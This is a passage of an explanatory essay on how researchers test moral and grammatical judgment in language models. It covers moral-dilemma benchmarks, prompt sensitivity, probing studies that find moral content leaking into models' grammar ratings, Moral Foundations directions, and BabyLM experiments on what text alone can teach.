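They traced part of the problem to how Takemoto's program had generated the cases. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about three times as often as it saved the smaller one, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more lives. It would also have seemed to favor pets over humans, because the program usually made the option that saved pets Case 1.

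Oh and Demberg balanced the cases and tried 16 versions of the prompt, changing the labels, the order and details such as punctuation. They also tested clear cases, in which the car could either kill people or spare them.

| Model | Same answer to all 16 prompts, dilemmas | Same answer to all 16 prompts, clear cases | Average accuracy on clear cases ("Case 1" or "Case 2") |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 4% | 90% |
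| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 27% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3% | 23% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 65% | 99% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understood the task but couldn't reason about competing values. That conclusion may be too strong. The standard was giving the same answer 16 times, and a model that gave its preferred answer to each prompt with a probability of 90% would meet it only about 19% of the time. Some answers would also have changed by chance if the researchers had repeated the same prompt. Someone who thinks two options are equally bad also has no reason to keep choosing the same one. Llama 2 13B mostly replied that it couldn't choose. Oh and Demberg consider that the better response, but they excluded the model because it gave so few usable answers.

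Still, the results undermine any claim about Llama 2 7B's values. Switching the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", which have no moral relevance, changed even the largest model's answers in about a fifth of the dilemmas.

Early chatbots were biased toward answering "yes", which caused a similar problem in grammar. Hu and colleagues avoided it by comparing sentence probabilities, but as the example of broken promises showed, that check doesn't work for most moral cases. For those, researchers have to rely more on asking the question in many forms and on including clear cases to test whether the model can handle the format.

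#### Newer models

Larger models answered more consistently in Oh and Demberg's study, but other tests still found inconsistency. In the 2026 test of moral rankings by Wasson and colleagues, which included GPT-5.2, reversing the order of the options usually changed the result. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the *Nature* roadmap for testing moral competence describes models giving different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's authors teaches, publishes UAB Reporter.

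Models can also favor a different answer on moral questions than on grammatical ones. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models tend to answer "no" in moral dilemmas and prefer doing nothing to acting. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to tell her sister a secret. A model that answers "no" to both "Should Ana tell her?" and "Should Ana keep it from her?" has given Ana no usable advice. Anyone who saw only the first answer would think the model favored confidentiality.

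### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes its wording but, in principle, not the case it describes. Oh and Demberg cite Agarwal and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that models' ethical reasoning and values depend on the language of the prompt. Language also affected models' predictions of everyday norms in the 90-society survey.

A model's judgments could differ between languages for several reasons. The translation may have changed the meaning, for instance by turning "inappropriate" into a word closer to "forbidden". The model may adjust its answer to suit Arabic speakers when the question is in Arabic. Or it may be worse at following instructions in a language with less training text. People can also judge a dilemma differently in a foreign language, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect.

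If a model judges the same cases differently in English and Arabic, comparing the verdicts can't show why, but additional versions of the question could. A researcher could state in both languages that the events happen in Cairo and that the answer should reflect what people there think. If the difference disappeared, the language had probably been acting as a hint about whose norms to apply. Testing clear cases in each language would show whether the model could do the task at all. The researcher would also need to reword the question within each language. If rewording it in English changes 20% of the verdicts and translating it changes 22%, there is little evidence of a language effect.

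### Why a matching verdict isn't enough

Snoswell and colleagues, who surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of models, argue that even stable answers that match people's in every language wouldn't make a model a good moral adviser.

Snoswell and colleagues object partly to the cases themselves. Nearly all the papers describe a situation in a few sentences that mention little except what matters morally. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work and testing the model on the last 1%. An assistant reading a manager's email, for example, would have to notice among the meeting times and invoices that someone is covering up an injury. Only one of the 69 papers gave models anything like this unfiltered information, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information before judging.

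Kilov and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that survey, tested the objection on six models. On standard cases, the models generally outperformed people without training in ethics. But when the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people.

Snoswell and colleagues also object to using people's verdicts as the answer key. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, and combining their answers can produce a contradiction. In this invented example, three people consider whether Dina was wrong to miss a friend's wedding. They agree that she was wrong only if she had promised to come and her excuse was too weak.

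| | Did she promise? | Was her excuse too weak? | Did she do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marcus | Yes | No | No |
| Paul | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another even though each person's answers are consistent. A model that matched the majority on every question would therefore get a perfect score with inconsistent answers.

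Snoswell and colleagues would test models against what people expect of one another in a society with many moral views, rather than against a single correct answer. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. They propose giving models long, unedited records of what an AI agent saw and did, to test whether the models identify a moral problem without prompting. They would also compare each step of a model's reasoning with an expert's, and test whether users can steer the model toward a different moral outlook without getting unreasonable answers.

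This proposal still needs some kind of answer key, because somebody must decide which verdicts are unreasonable. But people may find it easier to agree that an answer is unreasonable than to agree on the best one.

#### The *Nature* roadmap

The *Nature* roadmap, by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), focuses more on how a model arrives at a good answer. A model's training data may include the standard moral dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so it could repeat a sensible answer without responding to the facts of the case. The roadmap therefore calls for unfamiliar questions, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother, to test whether a model is only guessing the answer the questioner wants.

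Haas and colleagues also want researchers to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a case. As UAB Reporter explains, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference, so a competent judge should take the party into account and ignore the day.

A test needs both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that should not. Suppose a model changes its verdict in 60% of cases when a researcher adds a good excuse. If it also changes 60% of its verdicts when the researcher changes only the day of the week, the first result is little evidence of moral sensitivity. If changing the day altered only 5% of verdicts, the first result would be much better evidence that the model was responding to the excuse.

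Someone still has to decide which details matter in these tests, and cultures may disagree. A speaker's age might be irrelevant to an insult in one society and make it much worse in another. Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers may need a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

### The case for starting with verdicts

Verdicts are still a sensible place to start. If a model says it is fine to torture someone for fun, no explanation will make it a good adviser. Clear cases like this play the same role as obviously good and bad sentences in grammar. Even Snoswell and colleagues accept that extreme moral cases may have a correct answer.

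The more demanding tests also depend on verdicts. For example, to test whether a promise affects a model's judgment, a researcher adds or removes it and checks whether the verdict changes. Verdicts are also easier to score than reasoning. Nearly all the surveyed papers that judged the quality of a model's reasoning relied on people to do so.

The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models are probably already better at moral reasoning than the median person, and encourages doubters to try their own dilemmas on one. This usefully counters conclusions drawn from Llama 2. But readers who try this will usually describe the problem clearly, and the models in Kilov and colleagues' study also did well when problems were clearly described.

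If a model fails on clear cases, and a researcher has ruled out trouble with the format, the failure shows that the model lacks something. Success is less informative, because a model that judges clear cases correctly might still not detect the same problem in a long email.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores models' reasoning as well as their conclusions. According to the blog post *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models averaged 77.5% for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% for weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. The post gives the example of a manager considering firing a weak employee, which would leave the rest of the team with more work. A model might mention both the employee and the team without explaining why one should count for more. If it then recommended a warning, most people might agree, and a test that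 scored only verdicts would not detect the missing explanation.

### Judging an act and helping with it

A model's verdict also doesn't determine what it will do. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* compares models' verdicts with their behavior using moral dumbfounding, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's term for a firm moral judgment that a person can't explain. Bonnay and Enguehard (2024) give the example of a woman who cuts up her old American flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. She hurts nobody, but many people feel she has done something wrong.

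GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged harmless but taboo acts much as people did, though slightly more leniently. As with people, their ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how bothersome they rated it rather than how harmful. The study concludes that the structure of intuitive moral judgment can emerge from language alone. But all three models had also been post-trained, so the result may not come from language alone. And when the same model rates an act as both "wrong" and "bothersome", the two ratings may express a single judgment.

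The researchers then gave GPT-5 requests to help with the acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often helped with them. It always refused when a request in a control scenario showed malicious intent.

The study treats the gap between judgment and action as a failure to act on moral judgments, but there is a more charitable reading. A librarian who disapproves of cutting up flags might still help someone find a book on how to do it, because the act harms nobody and isn't the librarian's business. GPT-5's refusal to help with malicious requests fits this reading. It may follow a rule about harm when it acts, but disapprove of a wider range of acts when asked for its opinion. OpenAI's post-training could have produced these two habits separately. To test these explanations, researchers could ask people who condemn the acts whether they would help, and ask GPT-5 whether it thinks helping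 is wrong.

A model's verdicts can also fail to match its general principles. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about their moral values consistently, but that the values they reported barely predicted their verdicts on particular acts. A company that chose a model because it claimed to value fairness would have learned little about how the model would judge a complaint about pay.

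Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality much better than they act on it, so developers could use a model's judgments to train its behavior. This would work only if the judgments were good, which makes it more important to test them well.

### Why reasons count for more in morality

A person can speak English competently without being able to explain why "Joe's" sounds wrong in "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", so a test of grammatical knowledge can largely ignore speakers' explanations.

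People expect reasons for moral judgments more than for grammatical ones. Aharoni and colleagues, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), note that even young children justify their moral distinctions with reasons, values or principles. If you tell the woman with the flag that she did wrong but can't say why, she has some reason to ignore you, and you may begin to doubt your own judgment. Nobody would start saying "Joe's" in that sentence just because they couldn't explain what was wrong with it.

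Snoswell and colleagues add that justifying ourselves to people we disagree with shows them respect. Reasons also help people predict one another. If a model's answer is that a nurse should tell a patient about a mistake because the patient has a right to know, a hospital can expect the same answer about other mistakes. The hospital could predict much less from the verdict alone.

A person can be a competent judge without always being able to explain a verdict. In the web survey of trolley cases, most people who distinguished between two cases couldn't give a sufficient reason, but it would be odd to conclude that they had no moral competence. A person can also respond to a good reason without being able to state it.

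Conversely, a model can state a good reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. A fluent explanation might persuade people anyway. UAB Reporter quotes Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* roadmap, as saying that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. None of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict.

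Researchers can partly test whether a model's stated reason affected its verdict by changing one detail at a time. Suppose a model's answer is that Dina was wrong to miss the wedding because she had promised to come. A researcher can remove the promise and ask again. If the verdict is the same but the reason given is now that weddings are important, the promise probably wasn't necessary for the first verdict. It might still have contributed, since an act can be wrong for two reasons. The researcher would therefore also need a version in which only the promise could make her absence wrong.

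## Looking inside models for separate kinds of right and wrong

A model that rates lying as wrong and "book the" as ungrammatical might judge the two in different ways, or it might use one general signal for badness in both cases. Its answers alone don't always show which. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine the internal activity that leads to an answer. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied both answers and internal activity, and found that in many open models, the morality of what a sentence describes affects how grammatical the model rates it.

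### Finding a direction for morality

A model processes a sentence in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, the model's activity is a list of numbers, often thousands long. To find out how a model represents morality, Cho and colleagues gave it 48 sentences about admirable acts, such as hiding a child from soldiers, and 48 about terrible ones, such as engineering a virus to kill an ethnic group. They averaged the activity for each set and subtracted:

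direction = average activity for good acts − average activity for bad acts

They could then score any other sentence by how far its activity lies along that direction. To calculate the score, they multiplied each number in the sentence's activity by the matching number in the direction and added up the results. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way.

As an invented example of overlapping directions in two dimensions, suppose the moral direction is (1, 0) and the grammar direction is (0.6, 0.8).

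| | Activity | Moral score | Grammar score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "I returned the wallet" | (5, 5) | 5 | 7 |
| "I stole the wallet" | (−5, 5) | −5 | 1 |

Both sentences are well formed, but the one about stealing gets a much lower grammar score because the grammar direction partly overlaps with the moral direction. If the grammar direction were (0, 1), both sentences would score 5. Researchers measure this overlap by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0.6 here. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

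In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) had already reported a "moral direction" in BERT, an early Google model. They gave it questions such as "Should I lie?" and "Should I help?" and looked for the direction along which its activity varied most. This direction accounted for about a quarter of the variation and ran roughly from things one should do to things one shouldn't. Scores along it correlated with people's answers about the same acts.

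A direction like this shows that information about morality is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it. Earlier probes that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences have the same limitation. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activity along the direction and check whether the model's answers change.

### Well-formed sentences about terrible acts

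Cho and colleagues wrote a sentence about each of 17 acts: seven good, three neutral and seven bad. They added errors to make three worse versions of each sentence, bringing the total to 68. One group of 67 native English speakers rated grammar and another group of 67 rated morality, both on a scale from −10 to 10. Each sentence got about 41 ratings of each kind.

| Sentence | People's grammar rating | People's moral rating |
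|---|---:|---:|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I selling counterfeit cancer medications desperate patient. | −5.44 | −8.38 |

People judged grammar and morality separately, and their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 across the 68 sentences. But in 11 open models, about half of those tested, the correlation between each model's own two sets of ratings was between 0.29 and 0.48.

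For example, Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored a flawed sentence about a good deed far above a correct one about a bad deed. It gave −3.77 for grammar to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which people gave 8.22 on average. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages. Cho and colleagues describe both sentences as perfectly grammatical, but "saving" should be "savings", and people gave the sentence only 4.95.

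The table below shows how strongly several models' grammar ratings correlated with people's grammar ratings and moral ratings of the same sentences. A model that rated grammar exactly as people do would get 1 in the first column of figures and 0.05 in the second, because people's grammar and moral ratings correlated at 0.05.

| Model | Correlation with people's grammar ratings | Correlation with people's moral ratings |
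|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Cho and colleagues report that closed models didn't mix up grammar and morality. This is true of the recent ones, but GPT-3.5, an older closed model, did so more than any other chatbot they tested. Some open models, such as Kimi K2.5, hardly did. The strength of the effect was almost unrelated to a model's size and was similar within model families, so how developers train a model probably matters more than whether they release its weights.

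The influence also went in only one direction, as grammar had little effect on the moral ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.06 with people's grammar ratings. It rated donating a kidney as admirable no matter how ungrammatical the sentence was.

Price ratings showed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues added objects of different prices to the background of the same 17 acts, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the objects' value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and at only 0.30 with the actual prices (on a logarithmic scale). Some small closed models made this mistake too. The correlation with morality was 0.46 for GPT-5.4 Nano, but close to zero for the full GPT-5.4.

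If a model rates the grammar of test sentences that include crimes and good deeds, some of the variation in its ratings may come from the subject matter. Minimal pairs largely avoid this problem because both sentences describe the same act. Moral tests are less affected because the influence runs only from moral content to grammar ratings, so a few typing errors in a story are unlikely to change a model's moral rating of it.

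### Rare, unpleasant or immoral

Sentences about terrible acts might get low grammar ratings because they are improbable. Cho and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B. The probability the model assigned to a sentence was strongly related to its grammar rating but barely related to its moral rating. After the researchers corrected for probability, the two ratings still had a correlation of 0.49.

Terrible acts are also unpleasant to read about, so the researchers wrote another 68 sentences about pleasant and unpleasant things with no moral content, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a rotting rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 affected models, pleasantness had an average correlation of 0.18 with the grammar ratings, compared with 0.37 for morality. The correlation for pleasantness was statistically significant in only one model but positive in all 11, so unpleasantness may explain a small part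 of the effect.

The main test used only 17 acts, so an odd reaction to one of them could affect four sentences at once. But Qwen2.5 7B also mixed up grammar and morality in a new set, where bad acts came with pleasant details and good acts with unpleasant ones. The correlation in that set was 0.38, or 0.30 after correcting for pleasantness.

The effect depended heavily on the instructions. When Cho and colleagues added definitions of morality and of grammaticality as separate from meaning, the effect remained significant in six of the 11 models. Adding a few rated examples usually made it stronger. When they asked the models to reason step by step before rating, it disappeared in all 11. The affected models could therefore separate grammar from morality much better than they did when they had to answer at once. A bad rating was thus weak evidence that the model lacked the rule, as in the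 dispute over early chatbots.

### Testing whether the moral signal interferes

The models' internal scores for grammar and morality were also related, and their correlation reached 0.75 at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. At that layer, moral content affected the grammar scores, but grammatical errors had no clear effect on the moral scores. The ratings showed the same one-way influence.

To test whether this overlap affected the answers, Cho and colleagues reduced the influence of the moral signal in three open models while the models were rating sentences. The grammar ratings moved closer to people's. The price ratings improved too, and in Qwen2.5 7B their correlation with actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, didn't change, so the intervention hadn't altered all the models' ratings.

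This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between scores. It indicates that something along the moral direction interferes when these models rate grammar. But the acts used to find that direction were extreme, so it might also reflect heroism, danger or violence. Cho and colleagues found that it predicted people's moral ratings of 464 other scenarios, which makes it a reasonable measure of morality, though it could still measure other things too. Simply removing the signal didn't give reliable results, so the researchers had to use a stronger intervention, and they aren't sure why.

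Nor is suppressing the signal a good way to fix the grammar ratings, because it made the models' moral ratings worse.

The researchers couldn't examine the internal activity of closed chatbots, so they tested embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. They found a grammar direction in OpenAI's model by comparing phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written". Scores along this direction correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings but only 0.14 with grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues infer from this that closed chatbots may have the same overlap between grammar and morality internally and correct it before answering. But a direction that correlates so weakly with grammar ratings is a poor measure of grammar, and the scores may show only that sentences about good deeds resemble words of praise. The embedding model is also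 a different model from the chatbot.

### Whether the word "good" is to blame

Cho and colleagues suggest that the overlap begins in pretraining because people use "good" for deeds, sentences and objects. Post-training may then strengthen the overlap by rewarding many kinds of good answer.

They found some support for an origin in pretraining. In three models, scores for grammar and morality were related both before and after post-training. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable at the layers where the intervention had worked. But in Mistral Small, the correlations before and after post-training differed by 1.07 at one layer. A difference larger than 1 requires one positive and one negative correlation, so post-training must have changed the relationship considerably.

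The many uses of "good" don't easily explain some of the other results. People also call pleasant things like a hot bath good, yet pleasantness affected grammar ratings only about half as much as morality did. The word's many uses also don't explain why morality affects grammar ratings but grammar doesn't affect morality ratings. Cho and colleagues suggest that developers emphasize morality more in training, but this is a separate explanation.

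Developers may also have trained models to condemn wrongdoing so consistently that the models avoid giving a high number to any sentence that describes it. That would explain why the influence runs only one way and why price ratings are affected too. A clock's value has little to do with grammar, but a high rating next to a crime might still look like approval. This can't be the full explanation if the overlap exists before post-training, although the researchers measured only internal activity at that stage because models without post-training are bad at using rating scales.

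A third possibility is that when a model has to answer immediately, it may answer an easier question instead, such as how bad the sentence is overall. People sometimes do this too, as when they rate some even numbers as better examples than others. This possibility fits the finding that step-by-step reasoning removes the effect, but it doesn't explain where the overlap came from. To test the explanation based on "good", researchers could train two small models on the same text, except that in one copy "good" is replaced with a different word depending on whether it describes a deed, a sentence or an object. If the explanation is right, the model trained on that copy should show less overlap.

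### Care, loyalty and other moral concerns

Other researchers have looked for divisions within morality itself. They mostly use Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. In this theory, moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (roughly, purity as opposed to degradation) and, in later versions, liberty.

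Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied these six concerns in open OLMo models that had only been pretrained, training a probe for each concern to distinguish 32 sentences about it from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. If the model had only one general signal for moral content, the probes' six directions would be nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity close to 1. The average would be close to 0 if the concerns had nothing in common.

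| Six directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---:|
| Moral concerns, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.26 |
| Non-moral properties, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 |
| Non-moral properties, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The six moral directions were therefore distinct but had something in common. The directions for non-moral properties, which included tense, sentiment and grammaticality, had almost nothing in common when each property had its own matched sentences. The last row shows that the choice of comparison sentences can easily create an overlap. When the same neutral sentences were used for all the non-moral properties, their directions looked more alike than the moral ones, even though the properties were still unrelated.

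The low figure for non-moral properties measures how much grammaticality overlaps with properties such as tense, not with morality, so it doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues. The two studies also measured different things. Reblitz-Richardson's probes detect that a sentence is about loyalty or harm, whereas the direction in *Value Entanglement* separates good acts from bad ones. A model's activity could show that a sentence is about betrayal without showing whether betrayal is wrong. The overlap among the six moral directions might also reflect emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson did not separately rule out.

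Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested seven models before and after post-training. They compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, much as Turiel did with hitting and pajamas. They used the directions this comparison revealed inside the models to score Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. Before post-training, all 35 combinations of model and concern showed some separation between the moral posts and the social-norm baseline, even though the posts had not been used to find the directions.

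The separation was sometimes slight. The researchers report that a moral post scored higher more than 55% of the time in every combination, compared with 50% for guessing, and they used the layer with the clearest separation each time. Moral and conventional violations also involve different words and topics, so a model could separate them without treating one kind as more binding than the other. A test closer to Turiel's would keep the act the same, add the principal's permission, and check whether the model's activity changed more for wearing pajamas than for hitting.

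Post-training affected the separation differently across models, strengthening the signal for care in Llama 3.1 8B but weakening all five signals in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues also shifted the models' activity along each direction and gave them a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers moved steadily in the expected direction. This shows that the signals can influence answers, but not that the models normally use them.

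The studies disagree about how the concerns are grouped. Moral Foundations Theory puts care and fairness, which protect individuals, in one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, in another. *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an arrangement consistent with the theory in several mid-sized models, as well as similarities to patterns of human brain activity. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of the two groups. Care was most consistently paired with sanctity, perhaps because people write about both as protecting something vulnerable.

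That negative result is weak, because there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three. Even if the theory's division had fitted best, the probability of that by chance would have been 10%, above the usual 5% limit. But the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten in the main model, so there was little sign of an effect for a better test to confirm.

### What internal structure says about learning

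Finding that grammar and morality share part of a model's activity, or that they have separate directions, doesn't show whether the model learned them in the same way. They may overlap only because the model has to express both as a rating from bad to good. They could also be separate despite being learned similarly, just as someone can learn chess and French from books by much the same methods and end up with two skills that have little in common.

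Separate directions are also poor evidence for innate moral principles, which are part of the strong version of the comparison with language. OLMo started with no moral principles, yet pretraining alone gave it distinct directions for care and loyalty. If brain scans showed distinct patterns for the same concerns in people, those patterns might also come from learning.

The timing of the signals is more informative. Reblitz-Richardson examined 37 versions of OLMo saved early in pretraining. At the start, the probes did no better than chance at detecting whether a sentence had moral content, and the six directions were almost unrelated. The probes were right 73% of the time after 1,000 training steps and 97% of the time after 5,000. By then, the average cosine between the directions had risen to 0.34. It then fell slowly to 0.29 as the directions became more distinct. The model had not yet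 had any post-training, so predicting text was enough for it to learn to distinguish moral content from neutral content.

This supports part of the learning claim, since models also acquire much of their grammar by predicting text. But detecting that a sentence is about loyalty is closer to recognizing its topic than to judging an act. A better comparison would use the same saved versions to track how well the model separates well-formed sentences from flawed ones, and acceptable acts from unacceptable ones involving the same people and topic. If the two abilities developed at similar times and depended on similar kinds of text, that would be much better evidence that models learn them alike than any overlap in the finished model.

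## Training experiments on what text alone can teach

Comparing versions of a model saved during training shows when it learned something, but not which parts of the text it learned from. To identify those parts, researchers can remove certain sentences from the text, train a new model on the rest and test what it still learns.

Nobody could ethically run such an experiment on children. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) recounts, however, that the 13th-century Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II had infants raised without hearing any language, to discover which language they knew from birth.

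### Removing a construction

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days" but not "a five days", and "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun at all. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found only 2,448 examples of this construction in a collection of 100 million words, or about one in every 4,700 utterances. They trained some models on the whole collection and others on a version without those examples, repeating other sentences so that every model saw the same amount of text.

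They then tested the models on 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each came with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days". A model got an item right only if the good version scored above all four on SLOR, a measure that corrects for length and rare words.

Models trained on the whole collection got about 70% right, and models that had never seen the construction got 47%. Even 47% is far above chance, since random scores would put the good version first one time in five. Misra and Mahowald put chance lower, at 6.25%, because they treat the four comparisons as separate coin flips. The search may have missed some examples, but the results barely changed when the researchers scrambled 300 of the phrases and left them in the text. A few missed examples therefore probably don't explain the 47%.

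Other models saw the phrases only in an impossible order, like "five beautiful a days", and got 37% right when tested on that order. Models were therefore more accurate on a real construction they had never seen than on a fake one they had seen often, which suggests that something else in English helps them learn the real one.

Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases from the training text, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural as a single amount. This made new examples of the construction 36.5% less probable on average, while removing a larger amount of random text had less effect. The models also relied partly on a simpler pattern, that "a" comes before an adjective about 15 times as often as before a number. When the researchers evened out those frequencies, scores fell sharply.

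### When a model's success says something about people

Warstadt and Bowman explain when such results apply to human learners. Suppose a theory holds that learning a grammatical rule requires some advantage, such as an inborn principle or exposure to a certain kind of sentence. If a model learns the rule without that advantage, people probably don't need it either, as long as the model has no other important advantage that people lack.

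Their example is the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which has three clauses nested inside the main one. A researcher could remove every sentence like it from the training data and test whether the model still prefers "lives" to "live". If it does, children could probably learn this without such sentences too, because unlike the model they have seen girls and lawyers, which should only help. A failure would be less informative, because the cause could be the model's lack of that experience rather than the missing sentences.

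Even if a model clearly learns a grammatical rule from text alone, children could still be born knowing that rule, since innate knowledge would save them time. The same limit applies to tests of the proposed innate moral grammar.

### Child-sized training text

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Bigger is not always better* that a typical American child encounters fewer than 100 million words before adolescence. In 2023 they ran the first BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The contest uses BLiMP, a test of 67,000 minimal pairs.

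*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results so far. The table also includes a score that Wilcox and colleagues reported for Llama 2, a large model from Meta.

| | Training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-BERT, the best small model | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2, largest version | Far more | 84% |
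| One person | | About 90% |
| Majority of people | | 96% |

Small models can evidently learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But GPT-BERT is also trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The best model that only predicted the next word, as chatbots do, scored 75% with 100 million words of training text. The models are also trained on the same text repeatedly. The 2023 winner made hundreds of passes, although most of the benefit came in the first 20. The organizers have since limited models to ten.

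The models do worse on rules used to argue that knowledge of grammar is innate. To turn "The boy who is crying will go outside" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. A learner might instead move the first auxiliary verb, which works for "The boy will go outside" but here gives "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" Children consistently follow the right rule by about age four and a half, although sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to them.

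In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested this rule and three other kinds of rule that linguists have used to argue for innateness. Overall, models beat chance after 10 million words, but they learned less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. Building in preferences that might help a learner improved the models' grammar in general but didn't consistently help with these rules. Bazin and colleagues note that on questions, the models stayed close to chance at every amount of text up to 50 million words.

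Wilcox and colleagues are more optimistic. In the first contest, models did about as well on the parts of BLiMP that bear on innateness as on the rest. Nearly all the best models tended to use rules about sentence structure rather than superficial ones, such as whether a certain word appears, but Bazin and colleagues report that most of the models in the contest tended to use superficial ones. This is partly because the two teams counted different models, but they also disagree about one of the winners.

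Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from small models neither refute the argument for innate grammar nor show that innate grammar is necessary. They found that speech to children was not consistently better training text than Wikipedia, which suggests that children and models learn differently. Most of this evidence is about English, but Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new part of the contest covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

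### Objections to learning about people from models

Large models do much better on the difficult rules. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) found that GPT-4 correctly rated every "crying boy" test question in both English and Norwegian. Johnsen treats models as a way to test what text can teach, not as theories of the human mind.

But GPT-4's success shows only that an enormous amount of text is enough. Gabe Dupre's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, while recent large models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments. At 5 million words a year, a child would need 2 million years to hear 10 trillion. A large model's training text probably also includes linguistics books that discuss these same sentences.

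Dupre also asks whether models are free of built-in grammar. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have a mechanism for connecting words that are far apart, which might act like an inborn preference for grammatical structure. Warstadt and Bowman cite a 2020 study in which several kinds of neural network showed no such preference, but that result applies only to the kinds the researchers tested.

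Another objection is that a model could match people's judgments without having their knowledge. Text reflects writers' grammar, but also their beliefs, desires and mistakes. Dupre argues that the most compact way to predict text is therefore probably not the grammar that people know. If so, a model's success doesn't show that text could teach people what they know.

In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Warstadt and Bowman say that researchers can still compare what models and people know, and so test what is learnable. Researchers can also change a model's internal activity, as Cho and colleagues did for morality, to find out what information it uses. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi goes further, arguing that models are a better theory of language than the rules linguists describe, so people may not know those rules either. Dupre says Piantadosi would then need another explanation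 for the judgments that led linguists to propose the rules.

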